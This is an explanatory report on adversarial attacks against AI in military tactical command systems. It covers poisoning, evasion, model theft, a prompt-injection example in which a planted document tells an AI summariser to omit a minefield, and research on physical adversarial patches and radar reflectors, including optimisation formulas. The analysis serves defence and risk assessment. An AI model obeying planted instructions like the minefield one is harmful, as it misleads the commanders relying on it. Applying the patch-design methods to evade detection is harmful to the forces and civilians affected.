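# Adversarial risk to AI-enabled command systems at lower echelons and the tactical edge

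## AI in command systems near the front

Command and control (C2) is the people, procedures and equipment a commander uses to understand a situation, decide what to do and direct forces to do it. Armies have begun to build artificial intelligence (AI) into that equipment. Brigades, battalions and smaller units now have software that picks out vehicles in drone video, combines reports into one map and drafts orders. Some run it on tablets and vehicle computers within reach of the enemy. An opponent may try to mislead that software, copy it or stop it from working. It is an open question whether the systems furthest forward are also the most exposed to these attacks.

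In US doctrine, the authority to command stays with a person. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) reports that the Army's 2019 manual on command defines command and control as a designated commander's authority over, and direction of, the forces given to them for a mission. Under this definition, software can inform the commander but has no authority to command.

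### Echelons and their command posts

An echelon is a level in the military hierarchy, and the "lower echelons" are the brigade, battalion, company and platoon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives these typical sizes for US Army units:

| Echelon | Commander or leader | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Platoon | Lieutenant | 16–50 |
| Company | Captain | 60–200 |
| Battalion | Lieutenant colonel | 400–1,000 |
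| Brigade combat team | Colonel | 4,000–4,700 |
| Division | Major general | 12,000–16,000 |
| Corps | Lieutenant general | 40,000–100,000 |

A command post is the tent, building or group of vehicles from which a commander and staff run a unit. At battalion level, an older Army training text, *Alternate Command Post*, puts the minimum at three staff officers, one for intelligence, one for operations and one to coordinate artillery and other fire support. Higher headquarters have enough people to specialise. In *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, Watling (2023), an analyst at the British think tank RUSI, sketched a headquarters for directing long-range fire in which separate teams watch radar, satellite imagery, intercepted signals and other feeds and check the AI's analysis of each. It would fill ten vehicle-mounted containers and need seven more vehicles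 for power, support and communications.

Limited power and bandwidth explain much of this gap. Soldiers can carry only so many batteries, and both heavy computing and fast long-distance links drain them. Watling therefore expects most analysis to stay at higher levels while small units exchange short messages over local radio networks. Small units also have fewer kinds of sensors to compare, which Watling thinks makes them more likely to raise a false alarm about something beyond their line of sight.

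Distance from the enemy separates lower from higher headquarters less clearly. A company command post may sit within range of mortars and small drones, while I Corps commands soldiers across the Indo-Pacific from a headquarters in Washington state. But as Watling points out, long-range missiles and attack drones now threaten headquarters at any depth that matters to land forces. Larger headquarters respond by splitting into scattered groups that cannot function without their network.

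The AI a unit can run also depends on its echelon. Mario Roberts, chief AI officer for Army Intelligence, described the differences in an interview published by FedScoop as *Army's Mario Roberts on preparing soldiers for the AI era* and reported at more length by ExecutiveGov in September 2026. In garrison, on a permanent base, Roberts can put a model in the cloud and quickly extend it to many users. This stops working at lower echelons. "The things I deploy today in the cloud, I can't deploy at the edge," he said. Off-the-shelf models suit finance, resourcing and policy writing, and quickly repay their cost. At the tactical edge, the forward area where units work with portable computers and unreliable links, a model needs training in imagery, translation and other specialised skills. Roberts conceded that the Army had recently deployed one model in a way that turned out to be wrong for it,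 and said that the workforce does not yet have the skills to fine-tune, host and scale models.

Engineers get round part of the problem by training models at large facilities and sending the finished models forward. Charles Clancy of the research organisation MITRE explained in AFCEA's *Considerations of Machine Learning at the Tactical Edge* that training takes huge amounts of data and computing power, while the finished model is fairly light to run. However, Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command and control purchases, said in Heininger's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (2025) that the Army wants soldiers and developers to be able to fine-tune models at the edge. This would let a model adapt to local conditions, but it would also bring some of the training data within the enemy's reach.

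### What the AI does there

The most established use of AI near the front is finding objects in video. The Army calls the software aided target recognition. A model marks what it classifies as a vehicle or a person, and a human looks at the mark. Without it, soldiers watch a drone's feed and search large areas of terrain by eye. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) describes work intended to relieve infantry squads of that task.

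After an exercise in April 2026, Colonel Ryan Bell, commander of a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, told reporters that each of his staff sections had its own chatbot, a large language model trained on Army and joint doctrine (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026). Over ten days the brigade's intelligence section received more than 25,000 spot reports (short notices of something seen) and put all of them through AI. The brigade also used the models to analyse orders from division and send its own warning order to the battalions in under half an hour. In a defensive action, the battalions had their orders 72 hours ahead and spent that time on obstacles and rehearsals.

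The unit declined to use language models to draft courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses, although enthusiasts mention this use most often. Bell judged that the models handled three-dimensional space too poorly for the task but could help test plans that people had written. Other parts of the Army have also tried using AI to test plans. The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* reports that 32 students ran their plans through an AI-enabled wargame in a single day. Bell's judgement applies to the models one brigade had that spring, and newer ones may do better.

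### Four layers and one sighting

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the US Army's new command system, brings these functions together. Two divisions have tested it since 2025. In October 2026 the Army was delivering the software to I Corps and had hired nine companies to write further applications for a total of $93.6 million over one year, according to Ceder's *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026). *Army Modernization* (2026), by the congressional audit office GAO, gives a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

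GAO describes four layers, each of which depends on the ones beneath it. The transport layer moves data by radio, satellite and other links. The infrastructure layer supplies computers and storage, both in the cloud and in forms that work without it. The data layer is the shared store that all applications draw on, and it includes AI services that sort and analyse incoming data. The application layer provides what the user sees, including maps, fire-control tools and supply trackers. Major General Patrick Ellis, who helped to design the system, replaces infrastructure with an "integration" layer for the AI sorting in *How the Army Is Putting the Commander Back in Command and Control* (2025). Transport and infrastructure account for about nine-tenths of the $3.3 billion that the Army requested for fiscal year 2026. Welch said in DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) that radios and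 edge computers for lower echelons are harder to provide than data and applications for higher ones. At the July 2026 trial in the Californian desert, equipment overheated and connections dropped fairly often, and some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

An exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, in November 2025 shows how a single sighting travels through the layers. A Ghost-X drone circled as an airborne observer and sent live video over a mesh network, in which each radio can relay for the others, according to the vendors' account in ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025). The mesh network provided the transport, and a computer in the infrastructure layer had to run the detection model. Soldiers and company engineers had spent the previous week training the model on wrecked vehicles used as range targets, so that it would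 label each wreck a tank, as Ellis explained in U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025).

The data layer makes the model's detection available to everyone. In Ellis's example, an intelligence application marks an enemy position on the map with a red "X." The artillery application shows the same X at the same spot, and the supply application can track the falling supply of shells as the guns engage the position. At Fort Carson, the artillery application was the Artillery Execution Suite, which passed fire missions to the guns. The drone then observed the target again to assess the damage.

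Accounts differ slightly on the human's role between target identification and firing. Ellis told reporters that the model's identification of a tank "generates the fire mission". Heininger describes the model as nominating targets, after which the commander reviews the information and decides whether to fire. The accounts are consistent if the software prepares a mission that waits for approval, but neither specifies how closely anyone checks it before approving. ExecutiveGov reported at the time that Ellis also said the model did well on single targets but had not yet been tried on several at once.

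The system's main appeal is its shared data store. An officer of the 4th Infantry Division told Osborn (2026), in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, that many sources feed a single data layer open to all echelons. False data can therefore spread as easily as true data. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) counts more than 40 applications on the platform and says it could become one of the military's most attractive hacking targets.

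### The vocabulary of attack

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make an AI system give wrong output, reveal information or stop working. Three researchers at the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, sort these attacks by the stage of a model's life they target. Most of the examples that follow are theirs.

*Poisoning* corrupts the data from which a model learns, or the stored data on which it relies. For example, an enemy could paint red stars on its armoured vehicles in peacetime so that the model learns to identify them by the stars, then remove the stars in wartime. *Evasion* alters the model's inputs while it is in use, without changing the model. A crew that knows the model learned from pictures of desert camouflage could repaint its tank in woodland colours. Both methods have precedents in ordinary deception. The researchers compare poisoning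 to the phantom army that the Allies invented before the Normandy landings to skew German estimates of where the invasion would come.

*Model theft*, which the same researchers call reverse engineering, means copying what a model has learned. An enemy can capture a drone and extract its model, or send different vehicles past a sensor and note which ones it reacts to. A related method, the inference attack, recovers facts about the training data. An enemy might query a target-recognition model and discover that it was trained on pictures of a weapon that was supposed to be secret.

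In *prompt injection*, an attacker places text in material that a language model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. A document left in an abandoned bunker, for example, might contain an instruction for any AI summarising it to omit the minefield mentioned on page three.

The other two terms describe how much the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the enemy knows the model fully, for instance from a captured drone, and can calculate a paint pattern that defeats it. In a *black-box* attack, the enemy lacks this knowledge and tries one pattern after another, watching which vehicles the drones ignore. An enemy that steals a device can switch from black-box to white-box attacks, so the loss of a single device can affect more than the unit that lost it.

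### Attack, error or intrusion

Models can also fail without an adversary. Watling gives the example of a person walking under a cardboard box. A human observer would realise that someone is carrying the box, but a model trained to recognise people may report nothing because the shape no longer fits what it has learned. The example comes from a test in which US Marines fooled a robot this way, and it shows how little may separate an error from an attack. The miss is a model error if a refugee happens to be carrying a box overhead, but evasion if a scout does it on purpose. The model fails identically in both cases, so a log of its output could not be used to distinguish them.

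An ordinary network intrusion, such as someone using a stolen password to read or delete files, may leave the AI working exactly as designed. Watling regards some intrusions as inevitable in any command system that takes data from many sources over many links, and compares such systems to banking, where attacks regularly succeed but the system survives because banks watch their networks closely.

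The categories overlap once models draw on shared data. For example, a platoon's tablet regularly reports its position to the common map so that other units know not to fire there. The enemy spoofs the tablet's satellite navigation, and the platoon appears two kilometres east of its true position. The tablet sends the false position, and the data layer stores it. When an officer asks the staff chatbot where the platoon is, the chatbot gives the wrong location in a clear sentence.

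The model repeated its data correctly, and nobody tampered with it or broke into the network. If the enemy meant only to falsify the map, the chatbot's answer is a side effect of traditional electronic deception. If the enemy was counting on a model to repeat the report, the same act is an adversarial attack. It is also a kind of poisoning, because the false record sits in the stored data on which the model relies. If the enemy had typed the false position into a captured tablet that was still logged in, the act would also have been an intrusion.

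What the problem is called matters less than how to fix it. Better protection for the navigation signal would help, as would a check that flags any platoon that appears to jump two kilometres in a few seconds. Retraining the chatbot would not help. The chatbot still adds to the danger, because an officer looking at the raw track on the map might notice the jump, while a one-sentence answer may leave it out.

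## Does the risk rise closer to the enemy?

A chatbot at any headquarters could repeat a platoon's false position, so the example does not show that systems near the front are at greater risk. That claim needs reasons why distance from the enemy matters. The main ones fit into four premises about forward *nodes*, meaning the tablets, vehicle computers, drones and small command posts that take part in the network:

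1. The enemy has more ways to reach them.
2. The units that use them have fewer independent sources and fewer staff to catch an error.
3. Those units find and repair a compromise later.
4. The harm does not stay local, because forward nodes feed the picture that everyone shares.

### An early statement of the problem

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory made much of this argument before armies had the systems. In *The Internet of Battle Things*, Kott, Swami and West (2016) summarised a planning meeting about future networks of battlefield sensors, weapons, vehicles and wearable devices. They expected an enemy to jam the links, slip rogue devices into the network and present false scenes to the sensors. In *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, Kott (2018) warned that people and intelligent machines would be open to deception, and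 thought malware might be the most dangerous threat to the machines.

Kott believed at the time that machine learning needed major advances before it would be relevant on a real battlefield. He wrote that question-answering software could not cope with fast-changing data that an enemy had distorted. In a companion paper, *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018), he expected AI that interprets battlefield information and drafts plans to arrive between roughly 2035 and 2050.

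Some of the AI came sooner, including the 101st Airborne's staff chatbots. In July 2026 the Army declared NGC2 ready to spread across the force, and according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), the system lets every echelon from soldier to corps run AI. The warning about distorted data still applies to modern chatbots.

### More ways in

The war in Ukraine also shows a real attacker targeting frontline systems. RUSI's *Russia's Cyber Campaign Shifts to Ukraine's Frontlines*, by Dan Black, describes how Russian intelligence services shifted their priorities from civilian targets towards soldiers' phones and computers, beginning in the months before Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. They disguised malware as military apps and tricked soldiers into linking their Signal accounts to Russian devices. They also stole logins for Delta and Kropyva, the software Ukrainian troops use to map the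 battlefield. A Ukrainian security official told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2023), that the campaign showed how focused Russian hackers were on such systems.

The group Sandworm targeted the Android tablets that Ukrainian troops use to plan missions, hoping to reach other connected devices through them. Ukraine's security service said it had blocked the attempt, according to The Record's *GRU hacking tools targeting Ukrainian military devices detailed by Five Eyes*.

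Many of these methods do not require the target to be near the front. A message with a fake app attached can reach a general's staff as easily as a platoon. Being at the front may even rule out one method. Black notes that phones there are unlikely to be on mobile networks, where Russia could collect their signals through compromised telephone equipment.

Being closer to the enemy mainly adds physical ways to attack the system. The enemy can capture a device, alter what its camera sees or overpower its radio and navigation signals, although RAND has found some attacks on sensors impractical. The case that risk rises closer to the enemy is therefore stronger for physical access than for remote hacking. Most of the operations Black describes aimed to read Ukrainian data. They show that attackers can get into forward devices, but an attacker who gets in must still make the AI err in a way that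 helps them.

### Fewer people to catch the error

In *Talking to Ourselves*, an Army company commander describes leading about 130 soldiers who fight on the move with little bandwidth and no headquarters staff. Watling thinks a tactical commander cannot analyse data from most of the battlefield. Either a higher headquarters or software at the edge must pick out what matters. If that software drops a real report or adds a false one, few people in the company have time to notice.

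The Forge, an Australian military publication, recommends varied and independent sources as a safeguard. Kott and colleagues had hoped that large networks would provide them, because "lying consistently is difficult" when an enemy must fool many different sensors. A company has fewer kinds of sensors to compare than a division, so it gets less of this protection.

However, higher headquarters can overestimate how many sources they have. If the intelligence, artillery and supply applications all show the same red X, they may be repeating a single detection. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a related fault that engineers call a rumour, in which nodes pass the same data around and count it more than once.

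A larger staff may also lack the time to check. The 101st Airborne's brigade received an average of about 100 spot reports an hour, day and night. The Forge points out that putting a person back into the process risks losing the speed that made the AI worth having.

Forward soldiers can check what the system shows against the ground in front of them, which a distant staff cannot do. A platoon leader knows which side of the river the platoon is on, even if the tablet shows otherwise. The shortage of staff and sensors therefore matters most for things beyond the unit's line of sight, which are often what the unit wants the AI to find.

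### Later discovery

In ordinary cyber defence, software on each computer reports to a central site, where analysts look for malware and order repairs. Kott argued that this arrangement would often fail near the front. Jamming or radio silence would cut off the reports, and soldiers nearby would rarely have the skill or time to do the analysts' work. Kott proposed a software agent on each device that would hunt malware by itself, and accepted that it might sometimes delete important data or disable the computer it was protecting.

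Ukraine's experience supports the concern. Black writes for RUSI that outside helpers can see less of the activity on military networks and phones than on the civilian systems they defended earlier, and that responding remotely is harder. In one example, a Ukrainian expert said that Russians who take a dead or captured soldier's phone can keep reading the battalion group's messages for another month.

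Training also affects the delay, because a soldier who has never seen a model fail may take longer to recognise a failure. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, finds that the technology is advancing faster than the testing and training that troops need in order to trust it at the tactical edge, and expects adversaries to exploit that gap.

Still, a long compromise may do only brief harm because, as Watling notes, information has a shelf life. A false report that a bridge is intact is exposed when somebody reaches the bridge, perhaps within hours. A false assumption in a division's plan may last longer because nobody at headquarters can see the ground that would disprove it. Some attackers also hide poorly. The Record reports that the malware aimed at Ukraine's tablets was of low to medium sophistication and that the attackers made little effort to conceal it.

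### False data that travels

Older Army systems kept data apart by accident. *Our Network Can't Be the First Obstacle in the Fight*, a Modern War Institute article by retired General James Mingus and two co-authors, counts seventeen separate battle command systems that staff had to move data between by hand. The work was slow, but anyone retyping a report had a chance to question it. NGC2's shared data layer lets a report go up the chain of command without retyping.

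The 4th Infantry Division officer whom Osborn interviewed said that the commander gets the "rawest" data available for a decision and that information then goes back down to the tactical level. A false sighting from one company could therefore reach neighbouring companies as if it were the division's own information.

Hallyburton and Pajic tested this kind of spread in a simulated city. Vehicles and roadside sensors scanned the streets with lasers and sent data on the objects they tracked to a central computer, which merged it into one picture. The attacker held valid security keys for some of the sensors and could add false objects to their data, remove real ones or change their positions. Encryption does not protect against this attack, because the false data comes from a device with valid keys.

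Their defence compares what each sensor reports with what it should have seen, allowing for obstructions. When a sensor's readings repeatedly conflict with those of trusted sensors, the central computer gives it less weight. This cut the tracking error added by the attacks by 94 per cent and identified compromised sensors with almost 90 per cent accuracy. The method assumes that the central computer can be trusted. It also needs overlapping views, and on a battlefield one company's drone may be the only sensor covering a particular wood.

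Limiting each user's access can also contain an intruder. Babel's *The Ministry of Defense denied the disinformation of the Russians* says that each Delta user sees only part of the data and that the full picture exists only at the highest level. When the hacking group Joker DPR claimed real-time access to Delta, Dark Reading reported that the security company Recorded Future thought the group had more likely got into one user's account.

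These limits restrict what an intruder can read, but they do less against false reports the intruder enters if the compromised user's reports normally feed the shared map. Even a leak from one person can do serious harm. Black cites a lethal strike on Ukraine's 128th Mountain Assault Brigade in November 2023 that investigators traced to a single soldier's Signal account.

The enemy can sometimes distort the shared picture without attacking the network. Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds “eyes” of Ukraine’s partners with phantom advances* reports President Zelenskyy's explanation that Delta marks where Russian troops have entered but does not show their losses or identify sabotage or reconnaissance groups. An ally far from the front can therefore mistake a raid on a village for its capture.

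### Multiplying the risk

The premises fit into a simple product:

**Risk = A × M × (H × T + P)**

Here *A* is the chance that the enemy gains access to a node, and *M* is the chance that manipulation then succeeds. *H* is the harm per hour to the unit itself, *T* is the number of hours before someone detects the problem, and *P* is the harm passed on to other units.

The invented numbers below compare one division headquarters with thirty company nodes during a week of fighting. One point is the harm a company suffers from acting on a false picture for an hour. A false picture at division does 300 points of harm an hour, or ten for each of its thirty companies, because the division also directs artillery, supplies and reserves. That figure already includes the harm to its subordinates, so the division's *P* is zero. The company's *P* is also zero for now.

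| | Division headquarters | One company node |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of access (*A*) | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that manipulation succeeds (*M*) | 20% | 40% |
| Harm per hour (*H*) | 300 points | 1 point |
| Hours undetected (*T*) | 6 | 12 |
| Expected harm with nothing passed on | 18 points | 0.48 points |

The company node is twice as easy to reach and twice as easy to fool, and the problem lasts twice as long. But thirty company nodes together produce 14.4 points of expected harm, compared with 18 for the division.

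The enemy has a 1 per cent chance of manipulating the division's system and a 4 per cent chance of manipulating any one company's. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of the thirty companies' systems is compromised is about 71 per cent. An army could therefore be right to expect most of its compromises at the front and still have more to lose from a single one at headquarters.

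Including the harm passed on can reverse the result. On average 1.2 of the thirty attacks succeed, so if each success passes on *P* points of harm, the companies' total is 14.4 + 1.2*P*. This exceeds the division's total once *P* is above 3 points, which is the harm done by misleading the whole division for 36 seconds or by making one per cent of its picture false for an hour.

If each compromised company passes on 30 points of harm, the companies' total rises to 50.4. If a defence as effective as the one in Hallyburton and Pajic's simulation removed 94 per cent of the harm passed on, the total would fall to about 16.6 and the division would again carry more risk than the companies. Which level carries more risk therefore depends heavily on whether the data layer checks what forward nodes send.

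Other assumptions can also reverse the result. If the enemy's chance of reaching the division were 3 per cent, the division's expected harm would drop to 10.8 points, less than the companies' total even if nothing were passed on. The company nodes may also share a weakness. If the enemy captured one device and used it to raise the chance of fooling every company's model from 40 to 60 per cent, the companies' total would rise to 21.6 points. No public operational data are good enough to replace these inputs with measured ones.

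### Richer targets in the rear

A capable enemy might send its best hackers after the division because success there is worth much more. If that raised their chance of access from 5 to 20 per cent, the division's expected harm would rise to 72 points. Each company compromise would then have to pass on more than 48 points of harm for the risk to be greater at the front.

There is good evidence that enemies value targets in the rear. The Washington Times (2026) describes the data centres AI relies on as high-value targets and cites analysts who say the United States and Iran both attacked data centres in the Persian Gulf region. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* mentions Ukraine's strikes on Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka and notes that antennas, generators and vehicles make a large command post easy to find.

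Experts consulted for *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) named four attacks on military AI as the most likely: cutting undersea cables, spying in suppliers' laboratories, blinding reconnaissance sensors, and spreading misinformation to confuse algorithms. The first two would take place far from the front.

Missile strikes are weaker evidence about manipulation. When a missile destroys a data centre, its users soon know and can switch to any backup they have, but a false picture keeps doing harm because people continue to trust it.

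The danger of missile strikes nevertheless affects where armies put their AI. Watling argues that concentrating analysis at higher echelons puts it at unacceptable risk from long-range fire, so headquarters must disperse. Smaller, scattered teams then need automation to do the work of a large staff. That automation requires data that users can reach remotely, which opens the system to cyber attack.

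Dispersal also removes some of the advantages that headquarters had over forward units. When the network fails, staff in one place can run a cable between computers or walk over to a colleague, but scattered teams cannot. Watling expects small staffs to rely heavily on AI and thinks it will usually be impractical for a person to approve each step. A dispersed division headquarters therefore starts to share a company's weaknesses while keeping its own much larger *H*. The difference in risk between echelons may shrink because higher headquarters become easier to compromise.

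Taking AI away from the front would also have drawbacks. CSIS argues that a unit with a model on its own equipment can act when its links are down instead of waiting for a distant command post. A fair comparison has to include the harm from waiting as well as the harm from a manipulated model.

### Old vulnerabilities, larger consequences

Kunertova doubts that military AI creates fundamentally new vulnerabilities. Cyber risks already include stolen passwords, corrupted data and spoofed signals. In her view the consequences differ, because interfering with AI can do more harm to forces that rely on it to see and decide.

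Her experts ranked people as the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of data and algorithms, and computing power as the least. Russia's campaign against soldiers' devices fits that ranking, since much of it relied on tricking users. If the ranking is right, an army might reduce its risk more by protecting logins and training soldiers to spot a fake app than by buying a specialised defence for each model.

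Kunertova's thesis is compatible with the four premises, which concern how often a known weakness leads to harm and how much harm follows. AI does considerably increase the scale of one familiar weakness, susceptibility to visual deception. Camouflage that fools one scout may fail against the next, who stands elsewhere and has different experience. But if a hundred tablets run the same model, a pattern that fools one will probably fool the rest under similar conditions.

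## Deceiving the sensors that feed the command picture

A pattern that fools every tablet running the same model would be worth a lot of effort to an attacker. Such a pattern is easy to calculate on a computer but much harder to make work on a dirty vehicle filmed from a moving drone, and researchers disagree about how much harder.

### Calculating the pattern

A detection model takes in an image as a long list of numbers, which give the brightness of each pixel, and turns them into a score for each object the image might contain. Most small changes to the numbers barely affect the scores. But an attacker who has the model can calculate the combination of small changes that moves a score furthest. The standard formula is:

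**maximise L(f(x + δ), y) while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε**

Here *x* is the original image, *δ* is the attacker's change to it, *f* is the model and *y* is the correct answer. *L*, the loss, measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. The attacker tries to increase the loss, which engineers reduce when they train the model. The second part of the formula keeps the change below a chosen size, *ε*, so that a person is unlikely to notice it.

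The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, and how quickly. The simplest method changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss.

An invented example shows how small changes add up. A model gives a 10,000-pixel image a score of 1, and it reports a tank whenever the score is above zero. Turning one pixel from black to white moves the score by 0.01, so a change of 2 per cent of that range moves it by 0.0002. If an attacker changes every pixel by 2 per cent in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 2, to −1, and the model no longer reports a tank. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.02, because most of the changes would cancel out.

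An enemy who prints or paints a pattern faces different limits. The pattern covers only part of the image, though within that part it can be as bright as the ink allows. It also has to work from angles and distances that the enemy does not choose. Attackers therefore test a pattern in many simulated views and improve its average performance. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, use a formula that simplifies to this:

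**choose δ to minimise E[S(x, t(δ))] + Σ wⱼPⱼ(δ)**

*S* is how strongly the model still detects the vehicle when the pattern appears in image *x*. *t* is a random change in angle, size, light or print colour, and *E* denotes the average over many such changes. Each *P* is a penalty, with weight *w*, for a feature that would be lost in printing, such as a colour the printer cannot produce.

A pattern that has to work in every situation is much weaker than one made for a single image. Shrestha and colleagues fitted a separate printable pattern to each of 24 simulated images, and all 24 succeeded. A single pattern designed for every vehicle, height and position succeeded on 10 of the same images.

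Distance weakens the pattern further by blurring it. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a decal two metres wide spans about 36 pixels. If the decal's pattern is 256 squares wide, each pixel blends about seven squares across its width, or about 14 at twice the height with the same lens. A longer lens restores the detail, so the number of pixels on the pattern matters more than the height. An operator who zooms in to identify a vehicle also gives the model a sharper view of the pattern.

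### Patterns, decoys and false signals

Printed patterns are one of several ways to deceive a sensor or the model behind it:

| Method | What the enemy changes | Would it fool a person too? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital change | The image or data after the sensor records it | Often not, as the change can be too small to see |
| Physical pattern | Paint, print or material on or near an object | Usually not, as the vehicle is still plain to see |
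| Decoy | An object or pattern that the model reports as a target | A good dummy tank would, a printed pattern would not |
| Signal spoofing | The radio, radar, laser or navigation signal that reaches the sensor | Usually, because the measurement itself is false |

Like the signal behind the false platoon position described earlier, radar can be spoofed. A transmitter can record an incoming radar pulse and send back an altered copy, which adds noise or false objects to the resulting image. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues argue that an enemy with such a transmitter has no reason to fool only the AI when it could also fool the human analyst. The enemy would, however, need to track the radar very accurately.

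The RAND team also set digital changes aside, because an enemy must already be inside the network to make them and could do more destructive things there. The team tested the remaining option, physical attacks, in the desert.

### RAND's Jeep

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in California while a photographer filmed it with a drone, at heights from ground level to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The test produced 22 video sequences, most of them shot at 400 feet. The attacker had full knowledge of the detection models. In a separate test on small pictures, RAND found that attackers without that knowledge could still do much of the damage.

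The team first added its patterns, or patches, to existing images digitally. Three models had each received extra training on a different set of overhead images. The table gives their scores with the larger of two patch sizes. Precision here means mean average precision, a combined score for finding and labelling objects correctly. Recall is the share of real objects that the model detects. Both run from 0 to 1.

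| Model's extra training | Precision, no patch | Precision, random patch | Precision, attack patch | Recall, no patch | Recall, attack patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Aerial photographs of cars | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Drone pictures of a Humvee | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

RAND's report describes this as cutting detection to nearly zero, which is fair for the model trained on aerial photographs of cars. The satellite model already performed poorly without an attack. The Humvee model lost almost all its precision but very little recall, which suggests that the patch worked more like a decoy than camouflage, mostly by adding false detections.

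The team then printed patches four feet square, fixed some to the Jeep's roof and laid others along its route. According to the report, at a height of about 100 feet (30 metres) the patches made the models mark the Jeep as two objects. Above that height the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

The technical paper reports a worse result. Hartnett and colleagues could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. The two accounts may be based on different standards, because the patches were meant to produce false detections inside their own area and suppress real ones nearby, and splitting the Jeep in two does neither. Close-up phone photographs of the patches did produce false detections, so printing alone did not make them fail.

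The team suspected that changes in scale were the cause. In one digital example, shrinking either the patch or the picture around it to 89.5 per cent of its original size removed the effect completely. However, the team trained only one patch to cope with changes in scale, and it did no better in the field. The team had limited computing power and did not test compact models designed for low-power devices.

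### Reflectors on radar

RAND's second experiment took place entirely on a computer. It used synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture from echoes collected along an aircraft's path and works at night. The team trained a model to find and identify ten types of military vehicle, then added simulated corner reflectors. These are metal plates joined at right angles that send a radar pulse straight back. A reflector one foot wide can appear as large on radar as an object of 500 square metres.

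Placing a reflector at the centre of each vehicle cut the model's mean average precision from 57 to 32 per cent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the model on pictures that included the reflectors raised its score back to 56 per cent. RAND concluded that reflectors were a poor way to hide, partly because a bright spot prompts someone to check the area with a camera.

Somebody has to notice the problem before the model can be retrained. RAND estimated that developing a fix would take days to weeks and distributing the software would take hours, but it gave no fixed time for noticing, which depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. A missed vehicle leaves nothing on the screen to investigate. A forward unit could therefore keep using the weaker model long after the enemy had started to exploit it, even though retraining works well.

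### Closer cameras

RAND's reassurance was mainly about distant surveillance. Its example of a realistic mission was an aircraft at 25,000 feet viewing a target 250 kilometres away. An enemy might need a patch the size of a football field to fool its sensors. Infantry drones and ground robots can view targets from tens of metres away, about the range at which the Jeep patches had some effect.

Other tests found effects above 100 feet. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) report results for printed patches about 1.2 metres long on the roofs of real cars. When filmed from about 40 metres, the patches cut the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal level. When a drone filmed them from about 60 metres, confidence fell to between 21 and 75 per cent of normal.

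A drop in confidence hides the car only if the score falls below the detector's reporting threshold. If a detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5, reducing the score to 20 per cent of its normal value (0.18) hides the car, but reducing it to 75 per cent (0.68) does not.

These numbers warrant caution. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. Woo and Lee also credit their table of physical results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the evidence may be no newer than RAND's. Part of the effect may also come from covering the roof. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut average confidence by 29 per cent, which is about as much as the weakest physical result but too little to explain the strongest.

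Shrestha and colleagues separated these effects by comparing each patch with an ordinary decal of the same size. Against four detectors, the optimised patch succeeded at most 2.6 percentage points more often than the plain one. It did better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. For one such model, which the attacker knew fully, simulated success from nearly overhead depended heavily on height:

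| Height | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 19–30 metres | 69% |
| 30–40 metres | 18% |
| 40–50 metres | 7% |
| 50–63 metres | 4% |

They also photographed printed decals on model cars, scaling the distances to match the simulated heights. None of the 21 attacks within the simulated range succeeded, but with so few photographs, the true success rate could be as high as 13 per cent. One attack succeeded at closer range, but the team excluded it because the simulations had not covered that height.

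RAND's conclusion still holds for high, distant surveillance but is weaker for small drones, because 100 feet is not a dependable upper limit and attacks can succeed much more often as the camera gets closer. However, none of these tests shows a full-size vehicle staying hidden from a current detector for a whole flight.

RAND's other objection, that simpler methods may work better, applies at any range. A tarpaulin or camouflage net can hide a vehicle from both the model and a soldier watching the video. RAND found the same with sound recordings, where software identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 70 per cent under a sophisticated attack on the AI, to 56 per cent with added static, and to 32 per cent with a lower sampling rate.

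### One good frame in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues at RAND also thought that good software could track a moving vehicle even if a patch defeated the model in 99 per cent of frames. At 30 frames a second, the model would still get one frame right every 3.3 seconds on average.

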